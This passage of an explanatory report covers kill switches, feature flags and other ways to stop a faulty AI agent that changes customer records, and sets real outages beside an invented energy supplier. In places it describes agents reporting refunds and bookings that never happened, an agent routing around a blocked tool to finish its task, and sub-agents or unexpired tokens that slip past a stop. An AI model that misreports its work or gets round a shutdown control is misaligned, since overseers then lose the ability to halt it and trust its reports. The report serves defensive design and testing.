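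FeatBit's *How to Build Agent Tool Permission Gates with Feature Flags*, from another flag vendor, recommends separate flags for tool access, human approval and an emergency list of forbidden tools. It also proposes an observe-only flag, which makes the software log the agent's calls without carrying them out. The supplier could use the log to check whether corrected instructions produce the right tariffs. It would have to make sure the agent didn't tell customers that their tariffs had changed while the flag was on.

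The same problem arises with every partial switch, because the agent is still talking to customers. In one of Gupta's examples, an operator turns off email mid-conversation, and the agent says it can't send the message but offers to draft it. AWS advises firms to define a fallback like this for each ability and to test the two together. When tariff changes are switched off, the tool could save the customer's request for later and return a plain statement that nothing has changed. Testing matters because agents in Advani's simulations often announced refunds and bookings that weren't in the database.

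### Other ways to stop the writes

The supplier can also stop the writes without a flag. The methods differ in what they stop and how quickly.

| Method | Speed | Precision | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag read before each write | Under a second to about a minute | A tool, value, customer group or version | Refused requests pile up |
| Disabling the agent's login | From the next request to the expiry of its current token | Everything that uses the login | The agent may fail without explaining why |
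| Pausing the work queue | From the next job, while running jobs finish | One type of job | A backlog builds up, and live chats may continue |
| Lowering the rate limit | From the next request | None, since it slows good and bad changes alike | Customers wait longer and errors continue |
| Redeploying older code or instructions | As long as the firm's release process takes | Removes the cause, if the older version lacks it | Earlier bugs may return |

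A login system usually gives an agent a token, a temporary pass that the agent presents with each request. Disabling the login stops the agent from getting a new token but may leave the old one valid. The login company Okta tells administrators to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens. Even then, existing tokens work until they expire unless someone revokes them separately. If the supplier's tokens last an hour and the agent has just received one, the agent could write another 30 wrong tariffs before the token expires.

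Agents that connect through Okta's own gateway are an exception. Okta says that deactivating one of them also blocks requests that carry an unexpired token. In Microsoft's login system, an access rule normally takes effect when the agent next asks for a token. Microsoft says this is typically when the old token expires, although certain critical events trigger an earlier check.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable one agent, the blueprint behind a set of agents, or every agent identity in the organisation. It warns that features may fail silently and increase helpdesk requests, and that teams barred from using agent identities may run agents under general-purpose ones, which makes their activity harder to trace. Microsoft recommends trying the organisation-wide rules first in report-only mode, which records what they would have blocked.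 This is sensible preparation, but running the trial during an emergency would give the agent more time to change records.

Despite the delay, cancelling the agent's login is a useful second method because it doesn't rely on the flag service or the agent's software. It only works if the agent has its own login.

Pausing the queue helps when requests wait in line for an agent. The requests stay in order, and staff can release them after the repair. In the batch example, however, pausing the queue would not stop the ten batches that have already left it. A flag that the harness reads only at the start of a task has the same weakness.

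Lowering the rate limit gives the operator more time to respond while the service keeps running. If the supplier had cut the agent from 600 changes an hour to 60 at 01:00 on Tuesday, it would have written 24 wrong tariffs by 09:00 instead of 240. The share of wrong changes would still be 5%, so a lower limit makes most sense when the operator suspects a fault but can't yet confirm one.

Redeployment can fix the cause of the wrong changes, while the other methods only block its effects. MuleSoft, an integration company owned by Salesforce, calls redeployment too slow for an agent that is already harming customers. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a faster switch, but AWS gives the same warning in its guidance. Gupta's suggested targets allow five minutes for a shutdown and 30 for a return to earlier instructions. If an agent sets 30 wrong tariffs an hour, the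 extra 25 minutes would affect about 12 more customers. It therefore makes sense to block the writes first and then replace the instructions.

### What carries on after the switch

A write that has already been sent to the database will normally go through. The gateway vendor PolicyLayer checks its rules before every tool call and says that nothing can bypass them, but acknowledges that it can't stop a call it has already forwarded. If ten copies of the agent are each making one change a minute, one or two records might still be changed this way.

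Even a few half-finished tasks can do considerable damage. Suppose a customer is moving house, and the agent has to change her address, close the old meter's contract and choose a tariff for the new meter. If the flag blocks the third step, she has a new address but no valid tariff. The supplier can prevent this by treating the three changes as one database transaction, which either completes in full or leaves everything as it was. The tool would then check the flag just before the transaction starts. If the steps run in different companies' systems, a single transaction usually isn't possible, so staff need a list of unfinished tasks to complete by hand.

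MuleSoft offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which ends traffic to the agent at once. A soft stop avoids half-finished house moves, but for the supplier's batches it could also mean 600 more changes, 30 of them wrong. The better choice depends on how long tasks last and whether the agent's decisions are the problem.

Software often resends failed requests automatically, since most failures are brief, so a request that a flag blocks may be sent again. Fairvisor's *Kill Switches* describes a gateway that answers a blocked request with the standard web code for "too many requests" and a suggestion to try again in an hour, which ordinary client software may do. At MintMCP, another gateway vendor, most clients that were failing succeed on their next attempt once an administrator lifts the block, with no further action needed.

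That is convenient after a network fault but risky after a wrong decision, because the request waiting to retry may contain the code the faulty agent chose on Monday. If the supplier fixes the instructions and turns the flag back on, the old request could write the wrong tariff. Before turning the flag back on, the supplier should discard the faulty agent's pending writes and keep the customers' original requests, so the corrected agent can decide again.

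Fairvisor also lets an operator give a block an expiry time. This prevents a forgotten block from shutting customers out for weeks, but a block that expires at 03:00 could let the agent resume while everyone is asleep. An expiry that sends a reminder would be safer for a tool with a known fault.

An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task. Gupta's talk describes a parent agent that obeys every flag while its sub-agent calls tools through a route with no flag check. Kelly, writing for the agent-control vendor Waxell, says that sub-agents may have their own sessions and tokens, which stay valid when the parent's process is stopped. A check inside the tariff tool applies no matter which agent calls it.

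A feature flag may not stop actions the agent has already scheduled, because they can run without the agent. If the agent arranged on Monday for a tariff to change on the first of next month, the billing system has that instruction and will carry it out under its own login. Someone has to search the schedule separately for these actions.

The 720 wrong tariffs also stay in place. MuleSoft advertises that an operator can restore a stopped agent with "no manual data repairs required", but this refers to the agent's state before the stop. Restoring the agent doesn't correct any records it already changed.

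### What vendors mean by "kill switch"

Products called kill switches do very different things. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that to stop one agent, staff review a warning and choose to quarantine the agent. This blocks it from the model proxies, the servers through which it reaches its language model. Without a model, the agent can't decide on its next write, but it also can't answer customers' questions. Administrators must apply the policy that blocks agents to each proxy separately, so an agent could continue through a proxy they missed.

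Redpanda's *Control & Govern* (2026) describes a broader control that cuts an agent off from its models, tool servers and other agents. A person can trigger it, or a policy can trigger it automatically.

ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large firms, demonstrated a kill switch in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* that one button revoked a simulated rogue agent's permissions, traced its actions and opened a security incident. Customers who later asked for the feature learned from a ServiceNow community post that it was still a month or two away.

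The post listed manual steps to use in the meantime, and a full stop can take several of them. One control cancels a running workflow, another ends a stuck process, and a third deactivates the trigger that would start the agent again. Switching the agent's status to "off" prevents only new runs. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025), which the company has kept updating, now include the finished feature. The feature can deactivate and reinstate ServiceNow's own agents and those on Amazon's platforms, with limited support for Google's, and can revoke session tokens through Okta.

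ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) uses the same name for a much slower safeguard, a program that runs once a day and looks for agents that a faulty trigger keeps starting on the same records. By default, it only sends a warning when at least 25 records have each set off the agent five times in a day. If an administrator selects the stricter mode, it disables the trigger after three consecutive days. The supplier's agent changed each account once, so this kill switch would not have reacted.

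A buyer therefore needs to ask what a switch blocks, who or what triggers it, and whether it affects work already running. Most answers come from vendors' documentation, which describes how the controls should behave but rarely includes measured stopping times.

### Keeping the switches working

One objection to flags is that they accumulate. A firm may add one for a trial, forget it, and later find that two old settings interact badly. Ten on-off flags have 1,024 possible combinations, and a firm is unlikely to test them all. Gupta recommends testing every combination of the prompt settings that flags can select, but six settings with three versions each have 729 combinations.

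The usual advice is to give every flag an owner and a removal date. A removal date works for temporary flags, such as one that introduces new instructions to 5% of customers. A kill switch has to stay, and Datadog advises marking it as permanent so that clean-up tools don't report it as out of date. It still needs an owner, because the person who built it may leave and the tool behind it will change. LaunchDarkly recommends reviewing a flag's fallback whenever the flag's settings change.

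Kill switches are somewhat easier to test than other flags because they only take abilities away. With ten of them, the supplier could run 12 tests: one with everything on, one with everything off, and one with each switch off alone. It could then test turning off pairs of switches that affect the same task, such as address and tariff changes in a house move. Most combinations would still be untested, which is a good reason to have few switches and to include one that stops all writes.

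Regular drills can show whether a switch still works. Gupta warns that a switch may work when it is installed but fail after a later configuration change, and the firm then discovers the fault during an incident. AWS adds that firms often test each recovery measure separately and never together. Some also store their emergency instructions in systems that depend on the agent platform, so staff can't read them if the platform fails.

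In a useful drill, the supplier would start a long batch of tariff changes on test accounts, and the person on call would turn the flag off halfway through, at night, using her own login and the written instructions. A colleague would then find the last change in the database, compare its time with when she turned the flag off, and check again an hour later for retries.

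## Have kill switches worked in real outages?

The best-documented evidence about kill switches comes from conventional software, not AI agents. Detailed reports on three incidents show mixed results. In June 2025, Google turned off faulty code with a kill switch, but this took 40 minutes. In December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch. In 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital had no kill switch for its faulty system and lost more than $460 million.

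These cases are useful evidence of how kill switches fail, but they can't show how often the switches work. Firms write long reports about bad outages, and a switch that stops a fault in its first minute may leave little to report. Cloudflare mentions that its switch had helped in several earlier incidents but doesn't say how many.

### Knight Capital had no way to stop

Knight handled roughly 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what went wrong in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router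 without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when it should.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg's code so that the flag would start the new function instead. But a technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

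On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares.

Senior staff at Knight noticed unusual holdings building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute.

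One attempted repair made the losses worse. Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which still held the old Power Peg function. New orders with the flag set then started Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback failed because the earlier version contained the fault, though it was a natural thing to try when the new release was the obvious suspect. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand them. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

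Knight also missed a chance to act before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of automated trading.

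The energy supplier could repeat the flag mistake on a smaller scale if it reused an old flag for a new tariff tool. Any server that had missed the update would run the old tool when the flag was set, so each new function should get its own flag.

### Google's switch worked, but recovery took longer

Google's cloud services use a program called Service Control to check that each request has permission and is within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check. According to Google's full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the region-by-region release didn't reveal a fault because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.

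On 12 June someone or something added a policy with blank fields to Google's databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

Google had already built a "red button" for turning off the new check. Engineers were working on the incident within two minutes of its start and had found the cause within ten. The button was ready at about 25 minutes and had taken effect everywhere by 40 minutes, half an hour after the cause was known.

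The button ended the crashes, but in the largest regions many copies of Service Control then restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Programs usually avoid this with randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Service Control didn't do this, so engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. According to a shorter report that Google (2025) published the next day, most regions recovered within two hours and the whole incident lasted three.

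Turning an agent off reduces the load on other systems, but turning it back on can cause a surge when the waiting requests arrive together. This is one reason to resume in stages.

Google's new quota check had a red button to turn it off in an emergency, but no feature flag to turn it on gradually, starting with internal projects. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a post on the software-reliability blog Surfing Complexity, describes this as puzzling because engineers usually build such buttons on top of flags. Google's report treats the two as separate tools.

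Google says a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before it affected customers. That is plausible but not certain. The release was already gradual, and the fault stayed hidden because no policy triggered the new code. A flag would have revealed it only if a policy with blank fields had also arrived while Google was testing. A flag could still have limited the damage, since the crash would have happened only where Google had turned on the new check. Google now requires flags, off by default, for all changes to critical programs.

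Flags can cause outages too. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that on 19 May 2025, three and a half weeks before the crash, a configuration change disabled a flag by mistake. Google's service for renting virtual machines had problems for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Cloudflare's switch caused the outage

Cloudflare's network passes web traffic to its customers' sites and filters out attacks. In early December 2025 its engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that the filter could inspect, to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customer traffic, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch.

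Cloudflare (2025) explains why this broke customers' sites. The filter works through a list of rules, most of which do something simple such as blocking or logging a request. An "execute" rule instead runs a second list of rules, and the testing tool used an execute rule. The kill switch made the software skip that rule, as intended. A later line of code then failed because it tried to store the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist. The bug had gone unnoticed for years because Cloudflare had never used the switch on an execute rule.

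| Time on 5 December (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The switch setting starts to spread |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

For about 25 minutes, almost every request to some Cloudflare customers' sites returned an error. These customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries, and all of them used an older version of its software with its standard set of rules. The newer version, written in a programming language with stricter checks, didn't have the bug.

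The engineers had followed a standard procedure, using a switch that had worked before, but its past success was little evidence that it would work on execute rules. The supplier could have the same trouble if it had tested its switch only on address changes. For example, after each house move the harness might write a summary that includes the new tariff code. Turning off the tariff tool with the flag would correctly block the tariff change, but the summary step would then have no code to include, so it might crash and stop address changes as well.

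Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports kill switches, because operators need ways to change a system's behaviour when something unexpected happens. But it notes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways for the system to fail.

### When nobody can reach the switch

A working kill switch can't help if the operator can't reach it, as happened to customers of LaunchDarkly, the flag company from the supplier example, on 20 October 2025. The trouble started at LaunchDarkly's cloud provider, AWS, which reported that systems in one region lost their connection to a widely used database service late the previous evening.

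LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving* describes an outage with two phases. In the first, from 11:50 pm to 11:40 the next morning, Pacific time, its website and programming interface became increasingly unstable. Affected customers couldn't log in or change flags, even though most servers could still receive flag settings. If the supplier's operator had been locked out for that whole period with no other way to stop the agent, the agent would have written about 355 more wrong tariffs.

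LaunchDarkly caused the second phase itself when, as at Knight and Google, an attempt to fix one problem created another. At 11:48 am its engineers made a change meant to reduce the load on the website. The change sent flag traffic over an older route whose caches were empty, and customers' software retried so often that it overwhelmed the service. Worldwide, about 99% of connection attempts from customers' servers failed. Europe recovered quickly, but the US service was down until just after midnight.

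A less visible failure followed an outage on 10 July 2026. At the time, LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) told customers that their software should keep running on stored or fallback values. But some servers that tried to connect during the outage received a false "not authorized" reply and stopped trying. LaunchDarkly (2026) warned that these servers might receive no flag updates until someone restarted them, and it kept the incident open until 29 July. A customer who missed the warning could have turned a flag off on a working control page without changing the old value on an affected server.

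The flag service recovered much faster from a later fault. LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 servers making new connections had problems for 12 minutes, while existing connections weren't affected. An operator could probably wait 12 minutes for the service to recover, but in a twelve-hour outage she would have to cancel the agent's login instead.

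Cancelling the agent's login can fail at the same time as the flag service if both depend on one cloud company. Google listed its service for managing logins and permissions among the products affected by its June 2025 outage. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work. An agent on one of those machines, using another company's language model, might have kept changing records while staff struggled to cancel its login.

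Staff may also lose access to their instructions. GitLab's *Incident Review* of the same outage says that its engineers had trouble opening Google's control page and couldn't open GitLab's own handbook. They struggled to remember whom to contact and which customer number to give Google, so a printed page with those details would have helped.

Cloudflare had similar trouble during an earlier outage, on 18 November 2025. Its customer login page uses a Cloudflare product that tells people from bots. That product was down, so most users couldn't reach their settings. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from two weeks after the December outage, adds that in both incidents security controls kept some staff from the tools they needed. This may help explain why the reversal on 5 December came 21 minutes after the alerts, even though it took only about a minute.

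### How fast should a switch act?

Cloudflare's switch spread a fault to its whole network in a minute, then spread the correction just as fast. Engineers normally release new software to a few servers first and watch for errors before going further. A kill switch usually skips this step, because its purpose is to stop harm at once.

Cloudflare's view of kill switches shifted within weeks. After the November outage, its chief executive promised more global kill switches (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Seventeen days later, one of its existing switches caused the December outage. In the plan that followed, Cloudflare described near-instant changes as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and promised to release all configuration changes gradually.

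Cloudflare's 2026 follow-up, *Code Orange*, reports that the work is finished. A new system called Snapstone releases settings in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if something goes wrong. It can handle control flags like the one in the December outage. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly, which allows for exceptions in an emergency.

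Cloudflare also says this work would have prevented both outages. That seems likely for December, since the errors appeared almost immediately on the affected servers. If Cloudflare had first sent the setting to a typical 1% of the network and waited three minutes for an alert, about 0.3% of traffic would have been affected instead of 28%. There is less evidence on how the new system will handle other kinds of fault. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes another incident, before the work was complete, in which a change accidentally withdrew some customers' routes to the internet.

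A staged stop is worth the delay if each extra minute does little harm. If the supplier turned off tariff changes for one of its ten agent copies and waited three minutes before turning them off for the rest, the other nine would make 27 more changes, of which one or two would be wrong. That is an acceptable amount of harm for finding out whether the switch breaks something else. Knight lost about $30 million every three minutes on average, so a staged stop would have made little sense there.

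Cloudflare used the switch to turn off a harmless tool for convenience, and it could have done so gradually over an hour. A sensible rule would allow an instant stop only when harm is happening or about to happen, and require all other changes to roll out in stages. Staff should also be able to reverse an instant stop quickly, in case it does more damage than the fault.

### Testing a switch before it matters

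A test should cover every kind of action the switch is supposed to stop, and it should keep running after the stop. At Cloudflare, a test that checked only whether the software skipped the execute rule would have passed. The supplier should run whole tasks with the tariff tool off, including house moves, refunds and overnight summaries, and confirm that everything else still works. It should repeat the tests whenever the tool or the systems around it change, because a change like the one Knight made in 2005 can disable a safeguard without anyone noticing.

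The July 2026 fault calls for a different test, which checks whether servers still receive new settings. The supplier could create a harmless flag, change its value every morning, and have each server report the flag's current value. A server that reported yesterday's value would need a restart. The test takes almost no staff time and never interrupts the agent.

People also need practice. Cloudflare used to give only a handful of staff emergency access, with limited tools. It has since built backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people. LaunchDarkly ran quarterly recovery tests before its October outage and afterwards decided to make them more realistic. Regular drills can therefore miss important failures, especially if the login page, chat system and cloud provider are all assumed to be working. The supplier could run one drill without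 its flag service and the next without its normal login.

Drills carry some risk. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks accidentally kept using that data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with narrow fixes, such as a new item on its recovery checklist, and didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. If the supplier tests with made-up tariffs, it should use accounts that the billing system ignores and check afterwards that no test values reached real customers.

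### What carries over to AI agents

An agent's tools run on ordinary servers, databases, logins and flags, so its kill switch could fail in any of the ways described above. These incidents are a weaker guide to the rest of the response, because wrong edits are harder to notice than most outages and leave more to repair.

| Incident | When staff noticed | How long it lasted | What remained afterwards |
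|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | At the market open | About 45 minutes | Unwanted shareholdings, and a $460 million loss |
| Google | Within 2 minutes | 3 hours | Backlogs in some products |
| Cloudflare | After 3 minutes | About 25 minutes | Failed requests |
| Energy supplier (invented) | After 24 hours | 24 hours, plus the time to stop the agent | 720 wrong tariffs and 510 wrong bills |

A faster stop could have shortened the Google and Cloudflare outages considerably. At the supplier, reducing the stopping time from a minute to a second would prevent less than one wrong tariff on average, while noticing the fault an hour earlier would prevent 30. Knight is the closest match to the supplier's case because nobody read the early warnings, the system kept acting while staff looked for the cause, and the trades remained after the system stopped.

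Google and Cloudflare also decided that some of their checks should "fail open", so requests go through if a check breaks. This is usually better than an error for a web page, but it is a poor default for an agent's writes, because a broken permission check would let the agent change any record it could reach. When a check breaks, the supplier could still allow balance enquiries but refuse tariff changes and refunds.

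When a kill switch blocks a function, conventional software usually reports an error or tries again, but an AI agent can look for another way to finish the task. If it is blocked from moving a customer to a cheaper tariff, for example, it might close the account and open a new one on that tariff. Testers therefore need to give the agent realistic requests, leave all its other tools available, and watch what it does after the block.

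A safeguard in front of an agent can also take it out of service by accident. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change overloaded a safety filter used by all its Gemini language models. Customers saw more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, including in Dialogflow CX and Agent Assist, two Google products for customer service. Engineers fixed this by restoring the filter's previous settings and adding capacity. Nothing suggests that any agent wrote a wrong record, but firms that relied on those products had to serve some customers another way or make them wait.

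## When does stopping the service do more harm than the errors?

At 09:00 on Tuesday the energy supplier's agent is making 30 wrong changes an hour and 570 correct ones, and answering customers' questions. If the operator turns it off, all of that stops. Only some of the people and programs that use the agent can wait until the afternoon, so she needs to know which ones can't before she decides how much to stop.

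### How other systems come to depend on an agent

A supplier can come to depend on its agent without anyone planning it. Suppose the supplier first used the agent only for chat. Later the web team connected the home-move page to it because that was quicker than writing new software. Then the team for prepayment meters, where customers pay for electricity before using it, let the agent register new tenants. Meanwhile, the supplier didn't replace the clerks who left.

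AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises firms to list every critical process that depends on an agent and rank them by the impact of losing it. The supplier's list might look like this:

| What depends on the agent | Effect of a full stop | When it starts to hurt | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment meters | New tenants can't buy electricity | Within hours | A clerk registers them |
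| Chat | Customers phone instead | Within minutes | Phone staff |
| Home-move page | Forms get no reply | Within minutes | Save the form for later |
| Billing | Bills use old tariffs | At 02:00 | Hold the affected bills |
| Monthly sales report | Figures are out of date | After days | None needed |

People forget old connections, so a list made by asking them will have gaps. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, recommends staging failures with a service's largest users to see how they react. The supplier could refuse requests from one team's software for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon and see what breaks.

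If a service can't work without a component, it is down whenever that component is down. Google therefore recommends that a critical dependency have about a tenth of the downtime allowed for the service. If the home-move page must work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes a month, and the agent for about four. Stopping the agent for seven hours would use up nearly ten months of the page's allowed downtime, so the page needs a way to accept forms without the agent.

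### How a stop spreads

When the agent stops, a program that calls it may get an immediate refusal or no reply. No reply is usually worse, because the program keeps waiting until it reaches a time limit. In an example from Google, a service has 1,000 workers and receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 workers are busy. If 5% of requests stop completing and each occupies a worker for 100 seconds, those requests alone would need 5,000 workers. About 80% of all requests then fail, including most of those that had nothing wrong with them.

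*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a similar problem in real AI systems. In ten of its 150 incident reports, a slow tool caused timeouts to spread. In eight of those ten, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60–80% within minutes.

Retries add to the load. If three layers of software each try a failed request four times, one click by a customer can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. AWS warns that retrying a request that will never succeed also delays the person who could fix the error. A stopped agent should therefore refuse requests at once, with an error code that means "do not retry". Otherwise the waiting requests may overload it when it restarts, as happened to Google's Service Control.

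When the agent is stopped, clerks have to make its changes by hand. If each change takes a clerk five minutes, the agent's 600 changes an hour are work for 50 clerks. A supplier with ten clerks could make only 120 of them, leaving another 480 waiting every hour, and customers will phone to try again. AWS warns that staff may no longer have the skills to take over an agent's work. If that makes each change take ten minutes, the ten clerks will make only 60 an hour. Most of the waiting customers will only be annoyed, but a new tenant with an unregistered meter could spend a winter night without heating.

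Stopping a system can do more harm than its errors when the system is also keeping a hazard under control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machinery, describes the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope in Quebec with too few hand brakes set, so the air brakes were also holding it. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

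An agent can have a similar role. Suppose the supplier's agent renews a hold on debt collection every night for customers in hardship. If the operator turns the agent off and nobody renews the holds, the collection program will start collecting from those customers in the morning. Perez uses the term "sequenced shutdown" for systems like chemical plants, which operators must shut down in a set order. Here, someone would have to extend the holds before stopping the agent.

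### Comparing the costs

A stop is worth its cost when an hour of errors does more harm than an hour without the service:

**writes per hour × error rate × harm per wrong record > hourly cost of stopping**

Suppose, for illustration, that each wrong tariff does £40 of harm if staff correct it before the next bill. Keeping the service running then costs 600 × 5% × £40 = £1,200 an hour.

Read-only mode queues all 600 changes each hour, and the delay costs 50p per change, or £300 an hour. A full stop delays the same changes and also sends 500 questions an hour to phone staff at £3 each, bringing the total to £1,800 an hour.

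At these prices, continuing costs less than a full stop, and read-only mode costs much less than either. The break-even harm per record is the cost of a stop divided by the 30 wrong records it prevents, which is £60 for a full stop and £10 for read-only mode.

A small chance of serious harm can change the result. Suppose a wrong record has a 10% chance of costing £400, perhaps because the customer falls into debt. The expected harm per record is 0.9 × £40 + 0.1 × £400 = £76. Continuing then costs £2,280 an hour, and stopping the service completely becomes cheaper.

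That average can result from two different risks. If each wrong record independently has a 10% chance of costing £400, most hours will cost about £2,280. If there is instead a 10% chance that the fault makes every wrong record cost £400, an hour will cost either £1,200 or £12,000. A firm that couldn't survive many hours at £12,000 should stop the service sooner than it would based on the average alone.

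The operator also has to estimate the error rate. Suppose a clerk checks 20 random changes and finds three wrong. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. At £40 per wrong record, a full stop saves money if the rate is above 7.5%, and read-only mode does if it is above 1.25%. Read-only mode is therefore justified even at the low end of the range, but the operator can't yet tell whether a full stop is. She can switch to read-only mode while the clerk checks more changes.

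She may not be sure there is a fault. If the chance of one is one in four, the expected cost of continuing is £300 an hour, the same as read-only mode. At £40 a record, a full stop would cost more than it saved even if the fault were certain.

The formula leaves out the 720 records that are already wrong. It also treats the harm from stopping as constant, although a three-day wait is likely to harm a customer more than a one-hour wait. The operator should redo the comparison as the stop continues.

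### When another system needs fresh records

The prepayment meters make read-only mode more expensive. Suppose 12 new tenants an hour need registering, and each one left waiting costs £100 in emergency help and compensation. Any stop that blocks all writes then costs another £1,200 an hour.

| Situation | Continue | Full stop | Read-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £1,200 | £1,800 | £300 |
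| 10% chance that a wrong record costs £400 | £2,280 | £1,800 | £300 |
| Starting case, and meters need fresh records | £1,200 | £3,000 | £1,500 |
| The same, with two clerks registering tenants | £1,200 | £1,860 | £360 |

In the third row, continuing is the cheapest choice, even though the agent is still writing 30 wrong tariffs an hour. If a registration takes ten minutes and a clerk costs £30 an hour, as in the last row, two clerks can register all 12 tenants for £60, and read-only mode is the best choice again.

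If the operator already knew that only tariffs were wrong, she could turn off the tariff tool alone. That would delay 150 changes an hour, at a cost of £75, while the agent would keep registering tenants.

### The 02:00 bill run

Suppose someone had noticed the fault at 01:00 on Tuesday, an hour before the bills. Each wrong bill would require a corrected bill, a refund and probably a phone call, adding, say, £60 to the £40 for each wrong tariff. The 30 wrong tariffs the agent would write in the next hour would therefore cost £100 each, or £3,000, so even stopping the service completely would be worth the cost.

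But by 01:00 the agent has made 2,400 tariff changes, and the 480 that are wrong would still go to billing, at an extra cost of £28,800. To avoid that, the supplier has to hold the bills. If it costs £2 to hold a bill until staff have checked it, holding all 2,400 would cost £4,800.

Holding a bill costs £2 and sending a wrong one adds £60, so holding a group of bills saves money if more than one in 30 is wrong. Even if the operator didn't know the errors were confined to tariffs, she could justify holding the bills for all 9,600 changed accounts, because that would cost £19,200, still less than £28,800.

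### Stop first, keep serving, or agree on a threshold

One approach is to stop the service first and investigate later. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to make "stopping the bleeding" their first priority and resist the instinct to look for the cause. It says that freezing the system may be better than letting it keep running if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery. Knight Capital's losses grew while technicians looked for the cause, which supports this advice.

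Stopping first is clearly right when the harm is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a record. It also makes sense under uncertainty if stopping does little harm. A full stop at the supplier is harder to defend, because staff can still correct the tariffs and customers need the service. Google's broader advice in the same chapter is to make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, which may mean disabling only part of it.

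Others would keep serving and limit the damage. When Google Search is overloaded, it searches a smaller part of its index, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. A slightly worse search result does little lasting harm, but a wrong tariff stays in the database and leads to a wrong bill. Continuing at reduced quality therefore suits an agent's answers better than its changes to records.

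Slow detection is the biggest problem for this approach. In Paul and Nandy's reports, silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. An agent that sets 30 wrong tariffs an hour would affect about 3,000 records in 4.2 days. An operator who keeps the service running because she has seen only a few errors may have seen only a small part of the damage. Stopping first doesn't solve this either, because operators don't stop an agent that seems to be working.

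The remaining option is to agree on thresholds in advance. AWS's example is to switch to manual work when an agent's error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes, and it argues that clear triggers mean operators don't have to debate the decision under pressure. The supplier's wrong changes all register as successes, so its threshold has to count the wrong records found by people or independent checks.

Suppose a clerk checks ten random changes an hour and reviews the results every six hours, after 60 checks. The agent's normal error rate is 0.5%, and the faulty instructions raise it to 5%.

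| Rule | Chance of catching the fault in one review | Chance of a false alarm in one review |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one wrong record | 95% | 26% |
| Act on two wrong records | 81% | 4% |

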